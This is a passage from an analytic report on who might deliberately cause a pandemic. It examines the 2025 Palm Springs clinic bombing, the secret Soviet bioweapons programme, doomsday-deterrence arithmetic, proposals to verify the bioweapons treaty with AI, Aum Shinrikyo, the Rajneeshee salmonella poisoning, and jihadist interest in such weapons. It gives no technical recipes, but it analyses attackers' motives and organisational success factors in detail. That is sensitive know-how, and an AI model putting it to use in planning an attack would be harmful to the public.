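
### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Officials called it terrorism the next day. They said he had left writings that seemed to express anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children (PBS News, *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'*, 2025). According to ASIS International's summary, the FBI explained that he thought procreation exposed more people to future suffering and death.

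The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* went further and attributed the attack partly to "pro-mortalism". It described Bartkus's ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that "non-existence is best". In a recording quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), Bartkus allegedly called himself "anti-life" and described IVF as the epitome of "pro-life ideology". The Washington Times (2025) pointed out that he apparently did not use "pro-life" to mean the campaign against abortion.

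Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, 32, with supplying explosive ingredients. The Department of Justice said he shared Bartkus's views, and OPB reported that the two had met in online forums. A federal prosecutor also said Park had tried to recruit others online, according to NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). Straight Arrow News reported in *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* that Park died in federal custody within weeks of being charged, so he was never tried.

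This is close to the third motive, and it shows that someone who believes existence is bad can act on that belief violently. But it is not strong negative utilitarianism as philosophers define it, because an objection to being born without consent is about rights rather than the amount of suffering. Anti-natalism by itself also doesn't call for killing anyone. David Benatar, its best-known philosophical defender, distinguishes between lives not worth starting and lives not worth continuing. Bartkus's alleged pro-mortalism is nearer to the world-exploder's reasoning, but he bombed a single fertility clinic, and the Department of Justice did not accuse him of planning to kill all of humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman's statement needs a qualification after Palm Springs, but nobody is known to have tried to cause human extinction for this reason.

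The case weakens their argument about groups more than the one about individuals. Schwandner had to look for followers among the people he could meet in Chicago. If the charges were accurate, two men from different states who shared a very rare belief found each other on the internet and cooperated for months. Even an extremely rare belief can have enough adherents worldwide to fill an online forum. But in the official account, only two people were involved, and a shared belief would not have given them the staff or skills for anything much larger.

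The threat of prison did not stop Bartkus, who died in what officials described as a suicide bombing. Park flew to Europe four days later, which suggests he wanted to stay free. If an attack depends on helpers, the threat of punishment may deter some of them even when it does not deter the attacker.

It is much harder to infer from one bombing how many people have omnicidal intent. Bartkus may not have had it himself. At most, the attack shows that at least one person was willing to use violence for anti-life beliefs, or two if Park was guilty. Even the frequency of such attacks is very uncertain. If researchers had watched for 20 years and found only this one, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 expected attacks over that period. The long-run average could therefore be anywhere from one attack in several centuries to one every three or four years.

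To estimate how many people want humanity to end from the number of attacks, we would also need to know what share of those people ever act on the wish. If one in ten did, a single attacker would suggest about ten such people, but if only one in 100,000 did, there might be 100,000 of them. Investigators have no good way to measure that share, because people who never act seldom come to police attention and some who do act leave no explanation.

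## The Soviet programme and why a state would hold weapons it could not control

R.I.S.E. wanted to kill most of humanity but had little ability to do it. The leaders of the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which included smallpox and plague, but they had a country, a bloc of allies and an ideology to preserve. If the self-defeat objection is right, a government like theirs should have had no use for a disease it could not control once released.

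### Two opposite decisions

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics, which is nearly the self-defeat objection. He hoped other nations would follow the American example. Near the end of his statement he warned that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", a line quoted in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a disarmament specialist's blog post on The Trench.

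The United States gave up fairly little by this decision. Officials doubted that the weapons were much use in war, and the country had nuclear weapons to fall back on. As with mirror life, people found it easier to give up something they did not expect to need. The historian Milton Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

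Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer the weapons, but gives nobody the power to check whether they comply.

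According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The leadership had therefore already decided to violate the treaty when the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. The whole offensive programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March 1975.

### What the defectors revealed

The standard account of the programme is a 900-page history that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012. It describes an effort that began in the 1920s and eventually involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the expanded programme. Some belonged to the military, others to the ministries of health and agriculture or to Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. Before this expansion,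 the smaller programme had made weapons of smallpox and plague. During the same decades the Soviet Union was a leading supporter of the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox.

Western governments knew little about the Soviet programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute, defected to Britain. The Americans and British asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990, and their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying its existence to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher.

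In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials who had run it, but they stayed in their posts. More defectors came forward, and that September Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Negotiations over the visits continued until 1996 and then stopped. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the two historians as saying that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

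This secrecy makes it very hard to learn what the weapons were for. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that most of the information comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who lacked the clearance to know how the General Staff, the military high command, meant to use their work. Carus wrote in a 2014 review of the history that "we know almost nothing" about the weapons' military and strategic roles, so any account of Soviet motives is partly a reconstruction.

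### Why choose a disease that spreads?

In the most developed reconstruction, Soviet planners around 1970 expected a war with the United States to begin with a full exchange of missiles, which would leave the Soviet Union in far worse condition than its enemy. Zilinskas suggests that a contagious disease among the American survivors might have offered a way to reduce this disadvantage, by preventing the United States from recovering first. On this account, the weapon was meant for use against an enemy across an ocean, after a nuclear exchange.

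The scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed often named China as the likely target instead. Zilinskas argues that a contagious weapon would have made little sense there, because the disease could easily have spread to neighbouring countries with lower vaccination rates, and that planners would have preferred a non-contagious agent. If Soviet officers reasoned this way, they took controllability seriously and kept the uncontrollable weapon for the enemy from whom they expected the least blowback.

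Distance is a less convincing explanation given the weapons' limited range. Leitenberg concludes that the Soviet Union had no means of using them against the continental United States, so Europe and China would have been the targets. The Soviet Union had its own armies and allies in Europe. Either the planners hoped to extend the weapons' range later, or distance mattered less to them than the reconstruction implies.

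They may also have believed that their own people were safe. Soviet clinics had vaccinated nearly the whole population against smallpox, so an outbreak might have done much more harm abroad than at home. But the Soviet Union, like other countries, stopped routine smallpox vaccination around 1980, once the disease had disappeared from nature. With about 5 million births a year, some 50 million Soviet children born in the following decade would have had no protection.

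In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, and killed three, all of them unvaccinated. A 2002 study edited by Tucker and Zilinskas linked the outbreak to a Soviet weapons test. The link is disputed, but if it is correct, the first known victims of the Soviet smallpox weapon were Soviet citizens. The authorities contained the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination, which would have been hard to organise after a nuclear war.

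Reserving a disease for use after a nuclear exchange changes the self-defeat objection in two ways that pull against each other. Let S be the value, to a government, of the society it still has, and b the share of it that an epidemic would destroy if it came back. Then

expected blowback = b × S

Suppose S is 100 before the war and b is one tenth, so the government expects to lose 10. If the war destroys four fifths of the country, S falls to 20 and the expected loss to 2, which gives the government much less reason to hold back. But the war would also destroy hospitals, vaccine stocks and transport, and if that raised b to one half, the expected loss would be 10 again. A planner who accounted for the fall in S but not the rise in b would underestimate the danger to the survivors by a factor of five.

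The calculation also leaves out people outside the United States and the Soviet Union, who made up about seven-eighths of the world's population in 1970. A disease released among American survivors of a nuclear war might have spread to many of these people, and the war would have left rich countries unable to help. A state could therefore start a civilisation-scale pandemic without intending to kill everyone, though it would do so in a world that nuclear weapons had already wrecked.

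### A programme with its own supporters

Much of the programme's history has little to do with any plan to use the weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West by the late 1960s, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but several scientists told the two historians that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a route to influence and funding.

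His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological programme for about three decades. Smirnov's opponents in the Ministry of Defence thought the weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Very similar arguments had persuaded Nixon, but they failed in Moscow, partly because so few people were in a position to make them. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, Leonid Brezhnev left military questions to the military, and intelligence officers routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help generals win funding.

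Many of those involved also believed, or heard from the KGB, that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Until 1971 the American government had used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence a false story that the United States had a secret programme. The 2012 history calls this "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg later told Congress that it had not affected the decision to cheat, and pointed out that Central Committee papers never mention it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1971.

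Institutional momentum best explains why the programme lasted. Gorbachev was receiving false reports from his own officers, and Yeltsin seems to have thought he could close the programme by decree. Momentum explains less well why the weapons included contagious diseases, since Ovchinnikov's laboratories would presumably have welcomed money for any agent. Planners seem to have also held some belief about distance, vaccination or the aftermath of a nuclear war that made contagious weapons acceptable to them.

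The Soviet case weakens the self-defeat objection but does not refute it. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons to start an epidemic abroad, even as it was collapsing, which is what the objection predicts. But fear of blowback did not stop the state from acquiring them. The objection assumes that a government weighs the whole outcome as a single person would. In Moscow, the scientists were concerned with their budgets and the generals with the Americans, and the few people who could have considered all the consequences preferred not to.

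### Secret weapons and doomsday weapons

The Soviet programme cannot have been meant to deter an attack, because Moscow hid it. The United States could not be deterred by weapons it did not know about. Zilinskas notes that by concealing the weapons, the Soviet Union gained the possibility of surprise but gave up their value as a deterrent. After 1972 it had no real choice, since announcing them would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty.

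An openly declared disease would be another matter. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if its owner came under attack. The reasoning behind such a device is simple. Suppose an aggressor would gain V from starting a war, and believes there is a probability q that the victim would respond with a catastrophe costing the aggressor L. The war is unattractive when

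q × L > V

If V is 100 and L is 10,000, the threat works as long as the aggressor thinks the chance that the victim means it, q, is more than 1%. A large enough catastrophe can therefore deter an aggressor who thinks it very unlikely. But if the weapon is secret, q is zero and the threat fails however large L is. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on such secrecy, since the Soviet leader has built a doomsday machine but is waiting for a party congress to announce it.

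Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no state that had sought a weapon capable of ending humanity, but they worry that "the logic of deterrence and mutually assured destruction" could tempt one to do so, especially in an unstable political environment or if the Biological Weapons Convention broke down. The temptation would presumably be greatest for a government that feared invasion and could not match its enemy's nuclear weapons. Such a government would want the disease as a deterrent, because its release would be intolerable to everyone. The self-defeat objection is about people who want a pandemic, so it would not rule out a government that had no wish to release the disease.

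There are good reasons for a government to resist. Once deterrence had failed, carrying out the threat would kill whoever was left on its own side, and an enemy would know that. To be believed, the government might have to give standing orders to officers, or leave the decision to a machine, and so lose control of the thing on which its survival depended. Kahn rejected his own device largely because nobody could control it. It would also have to work perfectly for as long as it existed. If there were a 0.5% chance each year of an accidental or mistaken release, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be

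1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The treaty helps here even without inspectors. A state can break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did, but cannot advertise a doomsday disease without admitting the breach to nearly every government in the world. That deterrent would disappear if the treaty collapsed. It is also incomplete, because a government might hide its weapon for years and reveal it only in a crisis, when it had more urgent concerns than disgrace.

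### State programmes in 2026

The United States still accuses several governments of breaking the treaty or coming close to it. The State Department's 2025 compliance report covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. In a passage quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the department judges that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The department also says in the report that China's military continued research with potential weapons applications in 2024 and was using AI in the work, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In recent years the department has also judged that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Its concerns about Iran mostly involve research and intentions.

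In March 2026 officials, officers and scientists discussed these claims at a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises their views. The participants thought all four countries could almost certainly develop biological weapons. They thought Russia and North Korea probably had significant stockpiles and Iran probably did not, and they were unsure about China. They knew much less about what any of the four wanted, though they thought North Korea would probably use the weapons across large areas of South Korea in a major war, to make up for its weaker army.

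A contagious disease would be a strange choice for that purpose, because the two Koreas share a peninsula and it could spread back to the North, which has a much poorer health service. A leadership that wanted to win would do better with a weapon that does not spread, though one that expected to lose everything might not care. Outsiders cannot easily tell in advance which kind of leadership they would face.

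Some participants doubted the accusations because almost no public evidence corroborates them. Vaccine research and weapons research can look much alike, and governments carefully hide their weapons research. A Chinese defence paper of 2020 said the country had no interest in offensive biological weapons, and China has said nothing publicly on the subject since. That silence could mean a new secret programme or simply no change of policy. The Soviet case is a reason not to take public denials at face value, but not a reason to assume they are all false.

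The participants also agreed that state programmes have traditionally threatened crops and livestock more than people. A government could therefore want biological weapons, even large stocks of them, without wanting any that could spread between humans and cause a pandemic.

The workshop's participants had more trouble explaining why states have hardly ever used the weapons. Perhaps commanders have never worked out how to use disease in their plans, or fear that mass casualties would escalate a war. The taboo may be stronger than people assume, although some participants thought Russia and China were weakening it with false stories about American biological warfare. The workshop's summary concludes that the near absence of use "has no good explanation". Fear of blowback cannot be the whole explanation, because states have also refrained from using non-contagious agents.

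### The proposal to verify the treaty with AI

If governments could check on one another, they would have less reason to fear a hidden programme and would find it harder to hide their own. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists have since come to think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and methods serve both medicine and weapons.

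President Donald Trump therefore surprised them on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the problem alone but saw the change in American attitude as an opportunity. By December he was warning that nothing had followed from the speech.

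A lunchtime meeting followed in Geneva on 15 December. The first question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" The Trench's author, who attended, reports that Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research and investigate outbreaks. DiNanno also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. The American delegation submitted no working paper to explain the proposal. The annual meeting of the treaty's members was due to open the same day, but it could not begin its business because Russia had blocked the agenda.

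AI might well help analysts sift through trade records, publications and satellite pictures, but that would not amount to verification. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were working on weapons, and a system flagged 90% of those and only 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 9 guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false. (These figures are invented, and a real system might do much worse.) Somebody would still have to visit the flagged laboratories, and AI would not get them into Russia's three main military ones, which outsiders have been unable to enter since the Soviet period.

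Talks on strengthening the treaty continued through 2026 with little sign of the American idea. The February session ended with "modest progress" and a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). When the August session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on attacks on medical and biological facilities, CBW Events reported. Delegates then made some progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over export controls, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five days of negotiation left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group in a message that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels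 Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

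## Aum Shinrikyo: an apocalyptic group with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had almost everything that R.I.S.E. lacked. It had thousands of members, a fortune, trained scientists and a leader who preached that most people would soon die. It worked on biological weapons for several years but is not known to have killed anyone with them. On 20 March 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020.

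People who fear a deliberate pandemic cite Aum as a wealthy, educated group that tried to kill on a large scale with disease, while sceptics point out that it failed despite these advantages. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) recounts how the argument began soon after the attack. The terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman called the attack a "significant historical watershed", and the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator told a conference that more such attacks were likely. Between 1998 and 2001 the American government spent billions of dollars preparing for them. A few specialists objected, including Zilinskas, who later co-wrote the history of the Soviet programme, and David Rapoport, who thought much of the money was wasted. The expected attacks did not come, and some commentators think the preparations distracted officials from older methods, such as hijacking, before September 2001.

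### From preventing the apocalypse to starting it

Asahara Shoko, a partially sighted acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 with about fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he began to warn of a worldwide catastrophe in 1987. At the time, he thought Aum could prevent it if enough people renounced the material world and became enlightened.

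In late 1988 a member died during harsh religious exercises, and Aum's leaders hid the death. When another member decided to expose them, they killed him. Asahara justified the murder with a doctrine he called *poa*, under which killing someone about to commit a grave wrong saved that person from ages in hell. In November 1989 members also murdered a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and infant son.

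Asahara and other members stood for parliament in February 1990, lost badly and were ridiculed across the country. That spring he told his followers that humanity had lost its chance of universal salvation and that only they would survive the coming destruction. Members with scientific training started work on biological weapons at about the same time. Asahara first predicted the final war for 1999, then moved the date to 1997 and finally to 1995.

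Scholars explain this change differently. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *Destroying the World to Save It*, concentrates on Asahara, a guru who tried to make his own prophecy come true. Reader's book on the group describes a religious movement whose friction with the wider world escalated into violence. Shimazono (1995), in *In the Wake of Aum*, suggests a more practical motive for the renewed prophecies of late 1992. People were leaving the communes and few were replacing them, so a spectacular prediction might have restored the members' enthusiasm. He admits that this is largely conjecture. If Lifton's emphasis is right, a similar group would need a leader like Asahara. In Reader's account the danger depends less on one man, although very few religious groups in conflict with their neighbours turn to mass murder.

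Aum's first biological attack, in 1990, was meant to punish Tokyo's voters for rejecting its party. It failed, as did further attempts in 1993. Most of the group's known biological work involved anthrax and botulinum toxin, neither of which would have started an epidemic that spread from person to person. Members went to Congo in October 1992, apparently hoping to acquire the Ebola virus, but there is no good evidence that they succeeded. Aum is therefore a much better test of whether a group can kill many people with a biological weapon than of whether it can start a pandemic.

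### Members who kept the secret

Tucker's 1996 article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* put Aum's assets at more than $1 billion and listed offices in Bonn, Sri Lanka, New York and Moscow. The group claimed about 10,000 followers in Japan. About 1,100 of them had left their families to live in its communes, and three quarters of these were in their twenties or thirties, according to a membership list that police found. Senior members included doctors, lawyers and science graduates.

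Most members had joined in search of enlightenment, without knowing about any weapons. This complicates Kallenborn and Ackerman's reassuring argument that very few ideologies could unite a group around destroying the world. Members need not hold such an ideology when they join, because a leader can change the doctrine once they depend on him. Nakagawa Tomomasa, a qualified doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill the lawyer. He took it as proof that he had risen above ordinary morality.

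Aum also kept its secret far better than R.I.S.E., whose recruits went to the police within about two months. Its leaders told members only what they needed to know, so even some senior people seem to have been unaware of the extent of the weapons work. The leaders also kidnapped members who fled and killed some dissidents. A large conspiracy can survive if its leader controls what people know and frightens those who might leave. By the same arithmetic as for R.I.S.E., if 100 people knew enough to expose the programme and each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, exposure would be practically certain. If intimidation reduced that chance to one in 100, the probability that nobody talked would be about 37%, and at one in 1,000 it would be about 90%.

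### What Aum wanted

Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Aum's goal was an apocalyptic war, which Asahara thought he had to incite and would emerge from as a new Christ. Much of what the group did fits this goal. In 1990 Asahara announced a refuge where up to 2,000 people could live through a nuclear, bacterial or chemical attack, and said he wanted to build a better shelter elsewhere. In June 1994 Aum declared itself a government, with 22 ministries and Asahara as "sacred ruler". The plans for ministries suggest that he expected some people to survive.

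There is much less evidence that Asahara wanted everyone to die. In university lectures in late 1992, he predicted that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would destroy 90% of the urban population by the year 2000. If he meant every city in the world, about 2.2 billion people would have died and some 3.3 billion would have survived. He was predicting a civilisation-scale catastrophe rather than extinction, and he may not have planned to cause all of it himself. However, *poa* set no upper limit on the killing. Aum taught that everyone in the ordinary world was heading for hell, so its members could regard any number of murders as a kindness to the victims.

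The attacks that killed people had more immediate purposes. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case that involved Aum, and killed seven people. The following March, Asahara learned that the police were about to raid the group. Two days later, on 20 March, its members attacked the subway around Kasumigaseki station, next to the national police headquarters. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says this was possibly the first act of the cosmic war but more likely an attempt to disrupt the police. If so, it achieved very little, because the raids began on 22 March. Asahara later blamed his disciples in court. Japan executed him and twelve of them in July 2018.

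These explanations can all be partly true, since Asahara believed that the police belonged to the conspiracy he expected to fight. He probably wanted a war his followers would survive, and the raid probably determined when he ordered the subway attack.

The self-defeat objection therefore applied to Asahara. He had followers, property and an imagined government to preserve, and his main commune was not far from Tokyo. But he taught that spiritual training could make people "superhuman" enough to survive, and Aum later tried to prove that its practitioners had a special resistance to chemical and bacterial agents. A leader who believed this could expect a disease to spare his own side, just as the founders of R.I.S.E. expected their injections to protect theirs.

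A pandemic would have been useless to a leader mainly concerned with escaping the police, because it would be far too slow to stop a raid due within days. The raid also shows a weakness in deterrence by punishment, which works only if people can avoid the punishment by holding back. Asahara had come to believe that the police were coming whatever he did.

### Two explanations for the biological failure

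The most detailed study of the group's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy who led the project, was struck by how often members returned to biological weapons after failing, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Philipp Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, also concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade them.

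Danzig's team found that Aum's hierarchy both helped and harmed the work. Top leaders took part, which kept it within a small and committed circle, but they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", yet their occasional interventions frightened the group into shelving its programmes several times. This suggests that more vigilant police might have stopped Aum much earlier, and that a luckier or better-run group might have killed many more people. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty.

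Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, puts more weight on obstacles that any secret group would face. She focuses on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. They pass it on by working together for a long time, so a programme can hire qualified people and still lack the knowledge it needs. Secrecy makes this worse by limiting whom they can consult. Her later book of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. A scholarly ISSF roundtable on the book lists management style, "trust or tyranny", among the things that affect whether colleagues can share what they know.

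Aum was plainly closer to tyranny. Shimazono describes strong ties between each believer and the guru but weak ties among believers, and senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour. People in that position have good reason to hide their mistakes and little chance to learn from one another. The same divisions helped Aum prevent betrayal and keep its secret, but they also kept members from combining their knowledge, so they probably contributed to the group's technical failures.

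The two accounts overlap considerably. Danzig also said that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", and Ouagrham-Gormley does not treat organisation as fixed. They differ mainly over how well Aum's failure predicts the next group's. The sarin attacks support Danzig's caution, since the same guru and secretive organisation eventually produced a weapon that killed 20 people. But his team also concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, so Aum's success with sarin is limited evidence about biological weapons.

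The Soviet programme is another reason not to treat the barriers as absolute. Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy and political interference hampered it too, yet it produced weapons. It also had tens of thousands of staff and several decades, and no police force was trying to close it down. For a group like Aum, time may matter as much as money. Suppose that a group acquires the necessary ability at an average rate of s per year, and that police or informants stop it at a rate of d per year. If both rates stay constant, the chance that it acquires the ability first is

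s / (s + d)

If d is 0.2, so that such a group lasts five years on average, an s of 0.01 gives a chance of about 5%, and an s of 0.1 gives 33%. Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that s is very low for secret groups. Danzig's work suggests that nobody should rely on s staying low, and that Japan could have made d much higher. According to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley thought that AI did not remove the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. The later evidence on AI assistance tests this judgement.

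### The poisoning in Oregon

Aum's failure can make biological attacks look harder than they are, because its ambitions were so large. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh wanted to take over the government of the rural Oregon county where they had built a commune. Some of their leaders planned to make other residents too ill to vote in the November election. As a test that autumn, they poisoned people in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, making 751 ill but killing nobody. The group gave up the plan before the election and never won control of the county.

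At the 2026 Livermore workshop that Buchanan and colleagues summarise, one participant called the Rajneeshees the only apocalyptic group to have used a biological weapon successfully. "Apocalyptic" is misleading for this attack, because the plotters wanted to govern the county. They needed it to keep functioning and their own supporters to stay well enough to vote, so an uncontrolled epidemic would have defeated their purpose. The plotters showed restraint, as one would expect from the self-defeat objection when people have a political aim, but they still poisoned hundreds of strangers.

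Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Although investigators had hundreds of patients in one small town, they took a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. They did so only in 1985, after the commune's leaders had quarrelled and Rajneesh had publicly accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela. She later pleaded guilty and went to prison.

### How much one failure can prove

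Participants at the Livermore workshop thought that apocalyptic groups were generally too few and too small to develop biological weapons. Aum was exceptionally large and rich for such a group, so its failure is the best single piece of evidence that money and university degrees are not enough. But one failure is weak evidence. A group with a 95% chance of success would still fail one time in 20, so a standard 95% confidence interval based on Aum's failure alone would include even that success rate.

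The same people made Aum's attempts under the same leader, and could carry a mistake from one to the next. The attempts are therefore closer to one trial than to ten, and don't justify the upper limit of about 26% that ten independent failures would give. Another group also might not share Aum's weaknesses.

Aum alone refutes the claim that nobody with substantial resources would try to kill indiscriminately with disease. When its biological weapons failed, the group added another kind of weapon, so barriers to biological weapons may prevent a pandemic but still leave a city open to attack by the same people. It is unknown whether Asahara would have released a highly contagious disease if he had possessed one. The main reason to fear that he might have is his belief that training would protect his followers.

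## Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State: why political groups mostly chose other weapons

Asahara expected most of the world to die and his followers to live on, but the best-known terrorist groups usually want to govern a population they claim to defend. Al-Qaeda, which Osama bin Laden led until American forces killed him in 2011, says it fights for the world's Muslims. So does the Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. Both groups were interested in biological weapons, but each killed thousands of people by other means.

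### Al-Qaeda's programme before 2001

In 1998 bin Laden declared that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The next year his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. The journalist Peter Bergen quotes the letter in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*.

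Al-Qaeda acted on this interest. An American commission on intelligence failures compared what the agencies had believed before the invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 with what soldiers found there. Its chapter on al-Qaeda, *Case Study* (2005), describes an "extensive, well-organized" biological programme that had run for two years before the September 11 attacks. One counterterrorism official said the agencies had "entirely missed" the size of the programme's main project. But the commission agreed with the agencies' earlier judgement that al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with these weapons, and it left open how reliable some of the new reporting was.

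In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's investigation of the subject after 2001, writes that Zawahiri personally ran a project to develop anthrax for an attack on the United States. Anthrax is not contagious, so even a successful attack would not have started a pandemic.

Courts have hardly tested the evidence about al-Qaeda's biological programme, which comes mainly from captured papers, interrogations and intelligence reports. According to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025), Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain, helped to set up the anthrax laboratory. Malaysia detained him for about seven years without trial. In 2008 Afghan police arrested Aafia Siddiqui, an American-educated neuroscientist, with chemicals and notes about attacks in New York, but the jury convicted her of trying to kill the Americans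 who came to question her. In 2005 a London jury convicted Kamel Bourgass of a plot involving poisons and acquitted four alleged accomplices. None of these cases concerned a contagious disease.

### The laptop from Idlib

In 2014 Syrian rebels gave the magazine Foreign Policy a laptop from an abandoned Islamic State hideout in Idlib province. It had belonged to a Tunisian member who had studied chemistry and physics. The Jerusalem Post reported that the laptop's files included a 19-page document on biological weapons, which discussed plague, and a Saudi cleric's ruling that justified weapons of mass destruction.

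In *ISIS and Biological Weapons*, the political scientist Frank L. Smith (2014) pointed out that possessing a paper about such weapons is very different from possessing the weapons. The laptop is also weak evidence of what the group's leaders wanted, because the one member who kept the files might have collected them out of curiosity or on his own initiative.

Better evidence about the leaders comes from UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq. Its report *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* found that the leaders had authorised chemical attacks and paid bonuses to the units that carried them out. One attack, on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, killed two children and led thousands of residents to seek treatment. On disease, the investigators reported only that members had "explored at least the possibility" of developing anthrax.

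Before 2001, al-Qaeda thus had interest and an organised effort but little capability. The Islamic State had some interest and was far richer, but had no known biological effort of comparable size. It had about 30,000 fighters and at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's, according to Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel (2026). Its leaders clearly had no general objection to forbidden weapons, so their apparent lack of interest in contagious ones needs another explanation.

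### Rulings that permitted mass killing

The objection that a pandemic would be self-defeating seems to fit groups like al-Qaeda and the Islamic State well. A contagious disease would reach the people they claim to protect, and nobody could confine it to Americans or the governments they call apostate. Yet some of their clerics and strategists have defended killing on an enormous scale.

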